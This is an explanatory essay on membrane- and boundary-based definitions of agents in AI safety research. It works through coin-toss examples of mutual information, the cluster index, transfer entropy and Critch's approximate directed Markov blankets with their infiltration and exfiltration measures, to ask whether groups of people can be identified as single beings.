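# Membrane-based definitions of agents: when shared information makes a group one being

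## The proposal and the information theory it needs

In AI safety research, a membrane is the boundary through which influence between a being and the rest of the world should pass: a bacterium's cell membrane, for example, or a person's skin and senses. The idea belongs to agent foundations, the part of the field that tries to define mathematically what an agent is and where it ends. Most writing on membranes concerns single organisms or minds, as does most of Chris Lakin's (2024) LessWrong post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A commenter on the post argued that groups have membranes too. In the commenter's view, people who work together are connected by mutual information, the information they share, measured on "some variables about their locations and actions or something", and this makes them a "semicoherent shared being". The commenter's examples range from a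 friendship and a romance to a party, a company and a whole city.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Statisticians understand it well and can compute it from records, so the proposal is worth working out even though it began as an offhand remark in a comment thread. If mutual information were enough to identify agents, a researcher could take data on where people were and what they did, and calculate which groups of them form a single being. The same calculation on chemical data would find the cells. Nobody would have to say beforehand whether to look for cells, people or cities. The central question about the proposal, which the commenter left open, is whether any information measure can do this without a human choosing the scale first.

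### What the membranes were for

Lakin, under the name Chipmonk, collected his posts on membranes in *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*. He wanted a way to say that an agent is safe without first finding out what it wants. A bacterium survives only while its membrane holds, a nation stays sovereign only while nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can fend off manipulation. The post suggests that keeping an agent safe may largely mean keeping its membrane intact. The appeal is easy to see with a bacterium, because we don't know how to ask about its preferences but can check under a microscope whether it has burst. Lakin took the idea from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who regards boundaries as more basic than preferences and began a LessWrong series on the topic in 2022. Critch used the word "boundaries", while Chipmonk (2023), in an index page titled *boundaries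 membranes technical*, often prefers "membranes" for the same concept because it is easier to understand.

An intact membrane means that the agent stays alive and keeps control of what lies inside, but it does not guarantee anything good outside. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) describes the plan as locating the important boundaries in the world and then protecting them, which would deliver much of what "safety" means but not all of it. (davidad is the online name of David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher.) The important boundaries are chiefly those around humans, to some degree those around animals and plants, and "maybe" those around groups such as nations and institutions.

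A reader of Lakin's post asked what would break a membrane and offered seven test cases, and davidad's answer is the most precise statement in the discussion. A boundary in his sense divides up a causal graphical model rather than physical space. Such a model is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. The model sorts its variables into an inside, an outside and a boundary layer, and it has no arrows directly from outside to inside. Davidad compares it with the best model that has the same variables but no restriction on its arrows. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the restricted model's predictions worse, relative to the unrestricted model's, than they would have been without the action.

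Ordinary speech passes this test, even when it is distracting, because the model already contains hearing as a channel. Entombing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably fails it, since any normal model of a person includes the ability to walk to the next street. Less comfortably, destroying all of a person's food sources almost surely doesn't pierce the membrane, and neither does withholding a cure from a dying man. davidad accepted both results and added that a safety plan would need some positive goals alongside the prohibitions, such as supplying clean water and food. He said "maybe" about advertising and called it a weak point of the concept.

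Another participant raised the case of a virus. Most viruses enter a cell because the cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients. The difficulty is to explain why the virus's entry is a violation and the nutrients' entry is not, without referring to what the cell would prefer. davidad's criterion partly answers this, because an infected cell soon stops behaving as a model of a healthy cell predicts, while a fed cell carries on as before. But the criterion works only once someone has chosen to model the healthy cell, since a model of the virus's life cycle would predict the infection well.

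The group idea came up in response to a related worry. A reader pointed out that one can harm people without touching their membranes, for instance by killing their family or isolating them, and suggested that a person's membrane might extend over the parts of the world they care about. The commenter replied that the family has a membrane of its own. Isolation shows most clearly why a group membrane is useful. Suppose someone secretly blocks all calls and letters between two sisters who live in different towns. Each sister's body is untouched and her senses work as before, so it would be hard to argue that either has suffered a breach. Yet the link between them has been cut, which is hard to describe using only individual membranes. The commenter thought of a group's membrane as stretching along its communication links, and compared losing an internet connection to having that membrane severed.

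### Five premises

The argument lies scattered over several short comments. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. The members' variables share information. Knowing where one member is, or what that member is doing, reduces uncertainty about the others.
2. This shared information makes the group act, to some degree, as a single being.
3. The being has a membrane, and the members defend it more or less strongly depending on how much they do to preserve the group.
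4. Many such membranes exist at once and they overlap, so a theory has to give each one a weight and add them up.
5. For any of this to be useful, somebody must find a reliable metric, based on causal graphs and information theory, that identifies agents.

The comments contain no formula, list of variables or weights. They also don't specify the period over which to measure, which matters a good deal when one group is a party that lasts four hours and another is a city that lasts a thousand years. The phrase "or something" reflects how unfinished the idea is. An earlier remark in the same discussion described the sum over membranes as one component of an expression that "has several more missing parts".

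The first premise is a measurement, which anyone who has picked the variables can check. The third is a claim about behaviour, which can also be checked in principle by watching whether the members of a club turn up, pay their dues and recruit replacements. The argument is most likely to fail at premise 2, because of the word "makes". Commuters on the 8:15 train share plenty of information about their locations, but they are not a being in any sense the commenter would want. Something has to distinguish them from a family on the same train, and both groups may well share the same amount of information about location.

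Premise 4 can at least take a shape. For a finite set of candidates one could write

total = Σ w(G) · m(G)

where G runs over the candidate groups, m(G) is how intact the group's membrane is and w(G) is how much the group counts. This is a frame with nothing hung on it yet, since the thread gives neither m nor w. It does show how large the job is. Among n people there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, so ten people give 1,013 and a school class of thirty gives a little over a billion. Nearly all of these are junk, such as the set of pupils whose surnames happen to end in a vowel. The weights must send almost all of them to zero, and must do so by a general rule.

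The commenter wanted the rule to find bacteria and larger organisms by the same method, and to naturally give individual humans most of the weight without naming them. Another participant asked why the rule shouldn't just name humans. The reply was that this might work as a backstop, but that it could leave out dogs, or people outside whatever group the list's writers chose to protect. That is a decent reason to want a general rule, but it isn't evidence that one exists. A rule that somebody tunes until humans come out on top would also implicitly contain such a list.

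One reader suspected that, for any definition of a membrane, it would be easy either to describe ways of torturing the agent that leave the membrane intact or to show that the definition becomes unworkable once many similar agents have such membranes. Claiming one's entire state as the membrane avoids the first problem but not the second, because other people would then pierce it constantly, and the theory would become one of implied consent. The reply was that nobody had shown this for every possible definition, which is true, and that the sum over membranes is meant to deal with overlap. Neither side can settle the dispute yet, because there is no definition to test. Overlap is normal for groups, though. A woman who leaves her firm to look after her parents weakens one shared being and strengthens another, and a theory of group membranes has to account for both effects.

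The thread also contains a conjecture that challenges the original aim of leaving preferences out. The conjecture is that a condition on the membrane alone, with no reference to what is inside, will most likely be either too weak to stop an adversary from doing damage inside or so strict that enforcing it harms the being it protects. The thread supports this with a counting argument, that most conditions one could choose are bad, but gives no proof. Even if the conjecture is right, it does not rule out a well-chosen condition, which is what premise 5 requires.

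### Entropy, mutual information and one coin

One coin is enough to define the quantities that the proposal needs, and to show where premise 2 gets into difficulty.

Suppose a local radio station tosses a fair coin every morning and reads out the result. Ann and Ben, who have never met, both use it to decide whether to go to the park (heads) or stay at home (tails). Each follows the coin nine days in ten and otherwise does the opposite, and their lapses are independent.

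*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question settles. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can guess the result and usually be right. Ann is in the park on half of all days, so before the broadcast her whereabouts have an entropy of 1 bit. After it, she is 90% predictable and 0.47 bits remain.

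*Mutual information* is the drop:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left about X once Y is known. Ann and the coin share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Ann and Ben end up in the same sort of place when both follow the coin or both defy it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Someone who knows where Ben is can therefore guess where Ann is with 82% accuracy. That leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, so Ann and Ben share 0.32 bits. The quantity is symmetric, so knowing where Ann is gives as much information about where Ben is.

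So two strangers share about a third of a bit of information about their locations every day. They satisfy premise 1 but are not a shared being.

*Conditional mutual information* is the mutual information that two variables still have once a third is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Let Z be the toss. For anyone who has heard the radio, the uncertainty about Ann is already only 0.47 bits. Looking at Ben as well doesn't reduce it, because his lapses are independent of hers. Given Z, Ann and Ben therefore share 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits, so all the information they shared came from the coin.

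Cara and Dan are friends who never listen to the radio. Each morning Cara chooses between the park and home with even odds and texts Dan her choice. Dan goes to the same place as her on 82% of days. They are both in the park on 41% of days, both at home on 41%, and in different places on the remaining 18%. These are the same percentages as for Ann and Ben, so their mutual information is also 0.32 bits. This time, conditioning on the radio's coin leaves the mutual information unchanged.

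The test that premise 2 was missing could be to condition on the outside causes and call any remaining shared information a friendship, but this requires already knowing which variables belong to the group and which to its surroundings, which the calculation was supposed to determine. If the third variable is the text message, for example, anyone who has read it knows where Cara is, so Dan's whereabouts reveal nothing more about hers. The conditional mutual information then falls to zero, just as it did for the strangers. The calculation treats the toss and the text alike, even though the toss is an outside cause that happens to affect two people in the same way and the text is part of how the friendship works.

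The causal graphs of premise 5 are useful here because passive records of Ann and Ben can look the same as those of Cara and Dan, while an intervention tells the pairs apart. If we send Ann to the park regardless of the toss, Ben still goes on half of all days. If we send Cara and let her text as usual, Dan goes on 82% of days. But somebody has to run the experiment or trust a causal graph drawn up some other way, and we can't rearrange families or cities to see what happens.

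Even a perfect causal graph would not settle whether two people form one being. A detective tailing a suspect moves because the suspect moves, but nobody would call the pair a shared being. Requiring influence in both directions would exclude the detective, but it would also exclude Cara and Dan as described, since Dan only ever follows. Mutual information also misses some inseparable couples. It can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so a couple who never leave their house share zero bits about their locations, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. They would register only on some other variable, such as what they say to each other, and premise 1 does not specify which variable to use.

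### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. In the notation above, I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

Lakin's post suggests this as the mathematical form of a membrane. If all influence between an agent and its environment runs through the skin, someone who knew the complete state of the skin would learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. Real skins leak, so Critch's formal definition requires the condition to hold only approximately and measures the leaks. In davidad's test for piercing, the gap between the two models' prediction errors is also a conditional mutual information, provided that the errors are scored in bits and both models are the best of their kind.

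Markov blankets are easy to find, however. Cara's text message is a Markov blanket between her whereabouts and Dan's, by the calculation just made, but it is not the boundary of any person. One participant in the thread observed that people do not value most of the Markov blankets one could find, which is why premise 4 includes weights. The text also lies between the two friends, whereas a membrane around their friendship would have to enclose Cara, Dan and the messages between them, and separate all of that from the radio station, the other people in the park and everyone else who might phone.

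With two people, it is at least clear that the quantity to compute is mutual information, which compares two variables at a time. But a family of four has six pairs and eleven possible groups of two or more, and there are several defensible ways to add up the information its members share.

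## Measuring how much a group's members share

Adding up the information shared by each pair in a family counts some of it more than once. Suppose three sisters toss one coin each morning to decide where they will all go. Each of the three pairs shares 1 bit, which makes 3 bits. But learning where one sister is removes 1 bit of uncertainty about each of the other two, so describing the sisters together rather than separately saves only 2 bits.

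Statisticians avoid the double counting with a quantity called *integration*, also known as multi-information or total correlation. It is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group:

I(S) = Σ H(x) − H(S)

Here S is the group and the sum runs over its members x. The sisters' separate entropies add up to 3 bits, and the group's entropy is 1 bit because one coin determines everything, so their integration is 2 bits. For two people, integration is their mutual information. For a larger group, it is the second member's mutual information with the first, plus the third's with the first two, and so on. Integration is zero only if all the members behave independently of one another.

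Premise 1 was that the members' variables share information, meaning that their integration is above zero. But that is true of almost any set of people in the same town, if only because most of them sleep at night. The members of a friendship or a family should share more information with each other than with everyone else, so we need to compare these two amounts.

### The cluster index

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, took on a problem close to the commenter's. They objected to theories of intelligence that start with an agent already marked off from its environment, and they wanted to describe how such a boundary could form in a population of interacting elements. Their first sign of a boundary is the *cluster index*, a group's integration divided by its mutual information with everything outside it:

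CI(S) = I(S) / I(S; R)

where R is everyone in the data who is not in S. An index of 1 or less means that the group doesn't stand out, and an index far above 1 indicates a distinct cluster. The authors had large ambitions for this approach. The process that Weinbaum and Veitas (2014), in *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, describe is meant to apply to organisms, swarms, social institutions and robots alike, so the index is a fair candidate for the general rule that premise 5 asks for.

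The index comes from neuroscience, where Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues (1998) introduced it in *Functional Clustering* to find sets of brain regions that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. (Tononi later built integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, on related quantities.) They first tested the index on artificial data, using 1,000 samples of six variables that were correlated with one another and five that were correlated with nothing. The group of six correlated variables ranked first, with an index of 47. The next twenty groups all contained those six plus one or more of the other five.

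Tononi and colleagues then applied the index to brain scans of eight people with chronic schizophrenia and eight healthy controls, who performed three simple tasks. For 25 locations that had responded to the tasks, they found no boundary in either patients or controls. For a second set of eleven locations, the controls had a clear boundary between six in the left hemisphere and the other five, while the patients had none. The researchers had picked these eleven because they might yield a high index, and they presented the result only as a demonstration, not as a finding about schizophrenia. They concluded that all 25 locations in the first set probably belonged to a larger cluster that extended beyond the locations in the data. So a group that lies wholly inside a bigger one can appear to have no boundary, and finding the edge requires more data.

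### Four people and a coin

A small example shows how the index behaves. Ana decides by a fair coin each morning whether to go to the park or stay at home. Ben does the same as Ana on 90% of days and Cara does so on 75%. Each of them responds only to Ana, so whatever Ben and Cara have in common comes through her. (Ben, Cara and Dan, who appears below, are not their namesakes from the earlier coin example.)

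Ana and Ben share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and Ana and Cara share 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Ben and Cara are in the same sort of place on 70% of days, so they share 0.119 bits. To get the index for Ana and Ben, we also need the information they jointly share with Cara. This equals the 0.189 bits that Ana alone shares with Cara, because Cara responds only to Ana and Ben adds no further information about her.

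| Group | Integration (bits) | Shared with the third person (bits) | Cluster index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.531 | 0.189 | 2.81 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.189 | 0.531 | 0.36 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.119 | 0.601 | 0.20 |

So far this is what one would hope for. Ana and Ben form a distinct pair, and the other two pairs do not.

A fourth person, Dan, now joins the example, tossing his own coin and ignoring the other three. The integration of Ana, Ben and Cara is 0.531 + 0.189 = 0.720 bits, and their mutual information with Dan is zero. Their index is therefore infinite, so the trio scores higher than the pair, although nothing about Ana, Ben or Cara has changed. Without Dan, the trio had no index because there was nobody outside it to compare it with. A researcher who recorded only those three would report a pair, while one who also recorded Dan would report a group of three. This weakens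 the hope of finding groups without first choosing a scale, because deciding which people to record partly determines the scale.

Dan causes a second, smaller problem. The group of Ana, Ben and Dan has an integration of 0.531 bits and shares 0.189 bits with Cara, so its index is 2.81, the same as for Ana and Ben alone. The formula therefore cannot distinguish the pair from the pair plus an unrelated member. The artificial brain data showed a similar pattern, with the true cluster followed by twenty copies of it that also included unrelated members. This problem is easy to fix by dropping any member whose removal leaves the integration unchanged.

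The infinite index is harder to fix. In *The search for candidate relevant subsets of variables in complex systems* (2015), Villani, Roli and colleagues, who extended the method to systems that change over time, suggest screening out groups with an infinite index in advance. They say such a group may be interesting, "but not of the kind we are looking for". This is reasonable for their purposes but awkward for a theory of membranes, because a group that shares nothing with the outside has as complete a boundary as a group can have. Keeping these groups is no better, because two pen pals whose habits share a thousandth of a bit, and who are cut off from everyone else in the data, would tie with the most close-knit isolated village.

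In practice the denominator is rarely zero, because chance makes any two finite records look slightly related. The trio's index would typically be near 60 with a year of daily records and near 600 with ten years, so it would mostly reflect how long the researcher kept watching. The index of 47 in the artificial data was also finite only because of chance, since the five outside variables were unrelated to the six.

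### Groups of different sizes

In a footnote, Weinbaum and Veitas call their formulas simplified because they ignore differences in group size. Size strongly affects the index. Tononi's team also simulated eleven variables in which every pair had the same correlation, 0.32 on average, so there were no groups to find. For such a system, the uncorrected index works out to 0.22 for any pair and 6.9 for any set of ten. With the threshold of 1, every set of ten would count as a cluster and no pair would.

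Tononi and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each group with groups of the same size in an artificial system with the same total integration, spread evenly. After the correction, groups of every size in an even system have an index close to 1. They also expressed each index as a number of standard deviations from the average for its size, because the scatter also differs between sizes. For the same purpose, Villani and colleagues used a comparison system generated at random from the observed frequencies of individual states. Neither correction helps with Dan, because an infinite index divided by any finite average is still infinite.

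Tononi's team judged that testing every possible group was practical only for systems of one or two dozen variables. For larger systems, they proposed sampling perhaps 10,000 groups of each size and then improving the best ones by swapping members. Villani's team enlarged their best groups one member at a time, which usually works because a good group of five tends to contain a good group of four.

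That nesting is convenient for the search but makes the results hard to interpret. A couple, the couple with their children, and the whole street may all score fairly well, and the ranking doesn't establish which of them is the being. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that picking out the "more relevant" of several nested groups "may be an ill-defined and controversial problem", and they regard their output as a list of candidates that takes some ingenuity to use. That is sensible for a tool for exploring data, but premise 5 requires a metric that reliably identifies agents, and a list that a person must sort through falls well short of that.

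### Shared information and interaction come apart

Even if someone solved all of these problems, the index would still measure statistical dependence, whereas premise 2 is about people affecting one another. Either can occur without the other.

The two strangers who followed the same radio broadcast shared 0.32 bits without ever meeting, and integration grows with the number of listeners. A hundred strangers who each follow the toss nine days in ten have an integration of about 52 bits, compared with 0.72 for Ana, Ben and Cara. Including the radio station in the data doesn't help much. A single coin toss has only 1 bit of entropy, so the audience can share at most 1 bit with it, and the audience's cluster index is still about 52. Correcting for size wouldn't remove the problem either, because the listeners' movements are more alike than those of the rest of the town.

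According to Tononi's paper, integration measures the amount of interaction in a system only if the system is isolated or the correlated input it receives from outside is constant. Experimenters can at least try to hold that input constant in a laboratory. People in a town share weather, school holidays and train timetables, so they almost never meet this condition.

The opposite failure is a closely bound group whose members share very little information. The couple who never leave their house share zero bits, and a couple who stay in together on 99% of days and go out together on the other 1% share just 0.08 bits, a quarter of what the two strangers share. Dividing by the entropy would fix the second case, since that couple share all of the 0.08 bits they could share, but not the first, where it would mean dividing zero by zero.

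The same thing happens in simulated flocks. *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (Sattari, Basak and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard model in which moving particles repeatedly turn towards the average direction of their neighbours, with some random noise. Without noise, the particles soon all move in parallel, and knowing one particle's present direction then gives practically no new information about where another will turn. By this measure, almost no information flows between the flock's members when it is most cohesive.

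In a third kind of case, any measure based only on pairs misses what the group shares. Eve, Finn and Gus own a tandem bicycle, which needs two riders. Each day either nobody goes out or exactly two of them do, and the four possibilities (nobody, Eve and Finn, Eve and Gus, Finn and Gus) are equally likely. If Eve is out, her companion is as likely to be Gus as Finn, so Finn is out with probability one half. If Eve is at home, the other two are equally likely to be both out or both at home, so Finn is again out with probability one half. The same holds for the other pairs, so each pair shares zero bits. But anyone who knows where two of them are knows where the third is. Gus is out if and only if exactly one of the other two is out, a relation logicians call *exclusive or*, or XOR.

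Information that several variables give jointly and none gives alone is *synergy*, the only kind the tandem contains. Integration captures this information, which adding up pairs would miss. The trio's separate entropies add up to 3 bits and its joint entropy, with four equally likely outcomes, is 2 bits, so its integration is 1 bit. Realistic models of real systems can behave like this too. Villani and colleagues tested their index on small networks of on–off switches, of the sort biologists use to model genes, in which each switch depends on more than one other. Correlations between pairs of switches were negligible throughout, but in the network built from two independent parts, the index ranked a particular set of three switches first.

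Integration can also be high, however, when members merely duplicate one another. The three sisters who all obey one coin have an integration of 2 bits, twice that of the tandem riders and the most that three two-way choices can have. Weinbaum and Veitas recognised that if the members are too alike, the group has hardly any distinct behaviours and most of its members are redundant. They therefore wanted to balance integration against a second quantity, *operational complexity*, which should reflect how many different things the group can do. Their formula averages the mutual information between subgroups of a given size and the remaining members, then adds up these averages for sizes up to half the group. But the formula gives zero for completely independent agents, which they write have the highest operational complexity. It also gives 1 bit for both the sisters and the tandem riders, so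 it doesn't separate the case that worried them from a more interesting one.

Weinbaum and Veitas also think that these quantities leave out what a signal means to a human being, or what difference it makes to whoever receives it, because they depend only on the statistics of the signals. Those statistics may be enough for neurons. But if two people each answer one yes-or-no question a day, the statistics could be identical whether the questions are about lunch or about selling the house. Weinbaum and Veitas still maintain that integration at least shows that the members affect one another, and how much. The radio audience shows that integration doesn't establish even this.

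### Following influence through time

Several repairs exist for these failures, and each one requires more from the data than the last.

*Conditioning on the common cause* removes the false link among a hundred radio listeners just as it did for two, but only if someone knows about the broadcast and has recorded it. Conditioning on everything available, in the hope of including the cause, can create a new false link. Suppose two strangers each toss their own fair coin to decide whether to visit a café, and the café's log records only whether exactly one of them came. Their choices are independent and share no information. Given the log, though, one stranger's choice determines the other's, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

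The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. If each variable has six possible values, two people and one cause have 216 possible combinations, and a researcher has to see each one often enough to estimate its frequency. Ten variables have about 60 million combinations. Sattari and colleagues consider it usually infeasible to condition on even a few other group members.

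*Time-delayed mutual information* uses the fact that influence takes time. It is the mutual information between what one person does now and what another does later:

I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊τ)

where τ is the delay. If the radio station tosses a fresh coin every day, where one listener is today gives no information about where another will be tomorrow, and the false link vanishes. The trouble is that the real link between Ana and Ben vanishes too, if the records have one entry per day, because Ben responds to Ana's choice on the same day. A researcher would need records fine enough to show Ana leaving at nine and Ben following at ten. In other words, choosing τ means choosing a scale. Minutes might suit a party and years a city, and nobody has given a rule that finds the right delay without knowing what sort of group to expect.

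A delay also doesn't remove the effect of a common cause that persists. If the station repeats yesterday's result on nine mornings out of ten and reverses it on the tenth, one listener's whereabouts today give 0.20 bits of information about another's whereabouts tomorrow, even though the two are still strangers.

*Transfer entropy*, which Schreiber proposed in 2000, removes whatever the second person's own present would have predicted anyway:

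T(X→Y) = I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊τ | Yₜ)

Transfer entropy measures how much knowing X now improves a forecast of Y that already uses Y's present state. For the two strangers with the persistent broadcast, taking Y's present state into account lowers the figure from 0.20 bits to 0.05. It doesn't reach zero because the two listeners together reveal more about today's broadcast than one does, and today's broadcast helps predict tomorrow's. It reaches zero only when the researcher also conditions on the broadcast, so the researcher still needs a record of the cause.

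Transfer entropy has a direction, unlike integration. Weinbaum and Veitas think that lasting coordination requires influence to run both ways, and they concede that their measure doesn't show whether it does. With hourly records, transfer entropy would be positive from Ana to Ben and zero from Ben to Ana, because she takes no notice of him. If coordination requires two-way influence, the pair with the index of 2.81 is not a coordinated group.

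### Intrinsic, shared and synergistic flow

Transfer entropy and time-delayed mutual information can disagree even about two people who are fully observed. Let Ana toss her coin as before, and compare three rules. In the first, Ben goes today wherever Ana went yesterday. In the second, Ana and Ben both alternate between park and home, in step with each other. In the third, Ben changes place if Ana was in the park yesterday, and otherwise stays where he was. With a delay of one day, the flow from Ana to Ben in bits is:

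| Rule | Time-delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy | Intrinsic | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben copies Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both alternate in step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben switches if Ana was out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three columns show the decomposition that Sattari and colleagues use. Its central quantity, *intrinsic* flow, comes from cryptography. Ana's present and Ben's future are treated as two parties trying to agree on a secret, while an eavesdropper knows Ben's present and can process that knowledge in any way, such as adding noise or ignoring part of it. Intrinsic flow is, roughly, the information that the two parties can still keep from the eavesdropper. That amount is not computable in practice, so the researchers use an upper bound on it, the smallest conditional mutual information that any such processing can produce. Ignoring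 Ben's present entirely gives the time-delayed mutual information, and using it unaltered gives the transfer entropy, so the intrinsic flow cannot exceed either. Subtracting it from the time-delayed mutual information gives the shared flow, and subtracting it from the transfer entropy gives the synergistic flow.

The researchers tested this on pairs of simulated particles in which a leader influenced a follower but the follower had no effect on the leader. When neither particle remembered its own direction, the measures agreed, and all the flow ran from leader to follower. When the leader had a memory, both standard measures also showed a flow from the follower back to the leader, where no influence existed. Some of this flow counted as intrinsic because the leader's past had shaped both particles.

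In a further version, the leader kept its direction on every second step and picked a new one at random on the others. The intrinsic flow from follower to leader disappeared, but some transfer entropy remained, all of it synergistic. The follower always copies the leader's previous direction, so if the two directions match, the leader has just kept its direction and is about to change it, and if they differ, it is about to keep it. Knowing both directions therefore improves the prediction of the leader's next move, although the follower does not influence it.

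Discarding synergistic flow would be a mistake when detecting groups. In the third rule of the table, Ana determines whether Ben moves, and all of her influence is synergistic, so it would be missed. The tandem riders would also go undetected. Sattari's team lean towards discarding synergistic flow, describing it as extraneous when the aim is to measure what flows from one individual to another. Keeping it does let in some false links, because synergy can also appear where there is no influence, as with the leader and follower. The decomposition is better than a single number, but it can't prove interaction from a passive record.

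Synergistic flow between two members can still be informative about the whole group when the possible patterns of interaction are few and well understood. In simulations with one leader and 1, 3, 7 or 15 followers, the synergistic flow from the leader to one follower shrank as the group grew if the followers also influenced each other, and stayed about the same if they didn't. A researcher could therefore learn something about the whole group's interactions by recording only one pair. This is harder with real people because there are far more than two possible patterns.

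It would be hard to collect as much data about real people as those simulations produced. The researchers sorted directions into six bins and ran each simulation for 2 million steps, from 20 different starting points. A phone that logged its owner's location once a minute would need almost four years to collect 2 million entries, and by then the owner may well have moved house or changed jobs. Shorter records can mislead because chance alone produces some transfer entropy. With six possible locations and one year of daily entries, two people who have nothing to do with each other would show roughly 0.3 bits of it. Reducing the locations to two, home and away, cuts this to less than 0.01 bits, but the record no longer shows whether two people who are both away are in the same place.

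None of these refinements helps with the couple whose habits never vary, but a disturbance would. Villani and colleagues pushed some of their simulated chemical systems out of their settled state and analysed how the variables responded. A researcher can't easily do this to a married couple, and would have to wait for an event such as a broken boiler to drive one of them out of the house, then see whether the other leaves too.

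## The membrane as an approximate Markov blanket

Integration, transfer entropy and intrinsic flow all describe what passes between a group's members, whereas a membrane depends on what passes between the group and everything else. Andrew Critch developed such a definition in 2022 in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the most technical post in his LessWrong series. He had living systems in mind, but his examples of boundaries include a fence around a yard and a national border. His mathematics is not specific to single bodies, so we can try applying the definition to a friendship.

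### Four conditions

Critch defines a living system by four conditions:

1. It is a part of the world.
2. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from the rest of the world, in the sense that influence between the two has to go through the boundary.
3. The boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward.
4. The boundary and the interior together make decisions that perpetuate all four conditions, including this one.

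To make the first condition exact, Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. He then divides the state at each moment into four parts:

- V, the *viscera*, is his word for the interior. A person's thoughts and organs belong here.
- A, the *active boundary*, consists of the features of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, such as speech and movement.
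- P, the *passive boundary*, consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on the retina.
- E, the *environment*, is everything else.

The division must cover everything exactly once. Critch stresses that the four parts together make up the world in full detail, not a simplified model of it. The parts don't have to be separate regions of space.

Under the second and third conditions, E has no direct effect on V or A from one time step to the next, and V has no direct effect on P or E. The environment can therefore affect the viscera only through P, and the viscera can affect the environment only through A. For example, a lamp changes the light on the retina at one step, and the retina changes the person's thoughts at a later one. Critch calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". An ordinary Markov blanket is symmetric between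 inside and outside, whereas this one has separate channels for inward and outward effects.

Scott Garrabrant, whose earlier theory of Cartesian frames also divides the world into an agent and its environment, commented on the post. He welcomed the directions but doubted that real boundaries divide so neatly, since some parts seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. He suggested taking the smallest part of the boundary that carries all the information out of the viscera and the smallest part that carries all the information in from the environment, and letting the two overlap. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to the side with more control over it, as measured by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

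Critch's reply always gives an answer, but it can create leaks where a person would see none. For example, hosts and their guests might both be able to edit a calendar invitation. If the hosts have 51% of the control, the invitation goes into A, and every change a guest makes counts as the environment acting directly on A. Groups have many features like this, because much of what they do is negotiate with outsiders.

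### Infiltration and exfiltration

To measure the leaks in a real boundary, Critch asks how much influence flows along the arrows that should be missing. With primes marking the next time step,

infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

where Agg combines the values for all the time steps into one number. It can be an average, an average that gives later steps less weight, or a maximum.

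Suppose an observer knows a system's viscera and its whole boundary, and predicts the viscera and active boundary one step later. Infiltration is the number of bits by which also knowing the environment would improve that prediction. A noise that the ear has already picked up adds nothing, because it is part of the passive boundary. Exfiltration is the number of bits by which knowing the viscera would improve an outside observer's prediction of the next environment and passive boundary, if that observer already knows the current environment and the whole boundary. The boundary is perfect if infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

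*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's post from 2023, describes infiltration with the example of viruses in the air, which may affect a person in ways the person can't control, and exfiltration with the example of brain waves, which spread faintly into the surrounding fields. The account counts only infiltration as a violation of the boundary. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin likewise takes low infiltration as the sign that nothing has pierced a membrane. He says only that exfiltration, which he associates with privacy and mind-reading, may be useful to track too.

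### Decision rules

The fourth condition says that the system makes decisions, and Critch means something quite thin by this. A *decision rule* is any function r that takes the present viscera and boundary and returns probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary:

r(V, A, P) → probabilities for V′ and A′

The inputs to the rule r do not include the environment, E. The next step may depend on E, so the true probabilities have the form T(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E). A rule describes the system perfectly when r and T always agree.

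That can happen only if infiltration is zero, meaning that E makes no difference to the system's next step once V, A and P are known. If the system has the same viscera and boundary in two situations that differ only in the environment, the rule has to make the same prediction in both. If the system's next step is likely to differ between them, the rule is wrong about at least one.

Critch suggests measuring a rule's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, that comes from predicting with r when the true probabilities are T. With that choice, the link between error and infiltration becomes an equation for each time step:

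error of r = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P) + the amount by which r is worse than the best rule

No rule that ignores the environment can have an error smaller than the infiltration. The infiltration also equals the gap between the two models in davidad's test for piercing when each model is the best of its kind.

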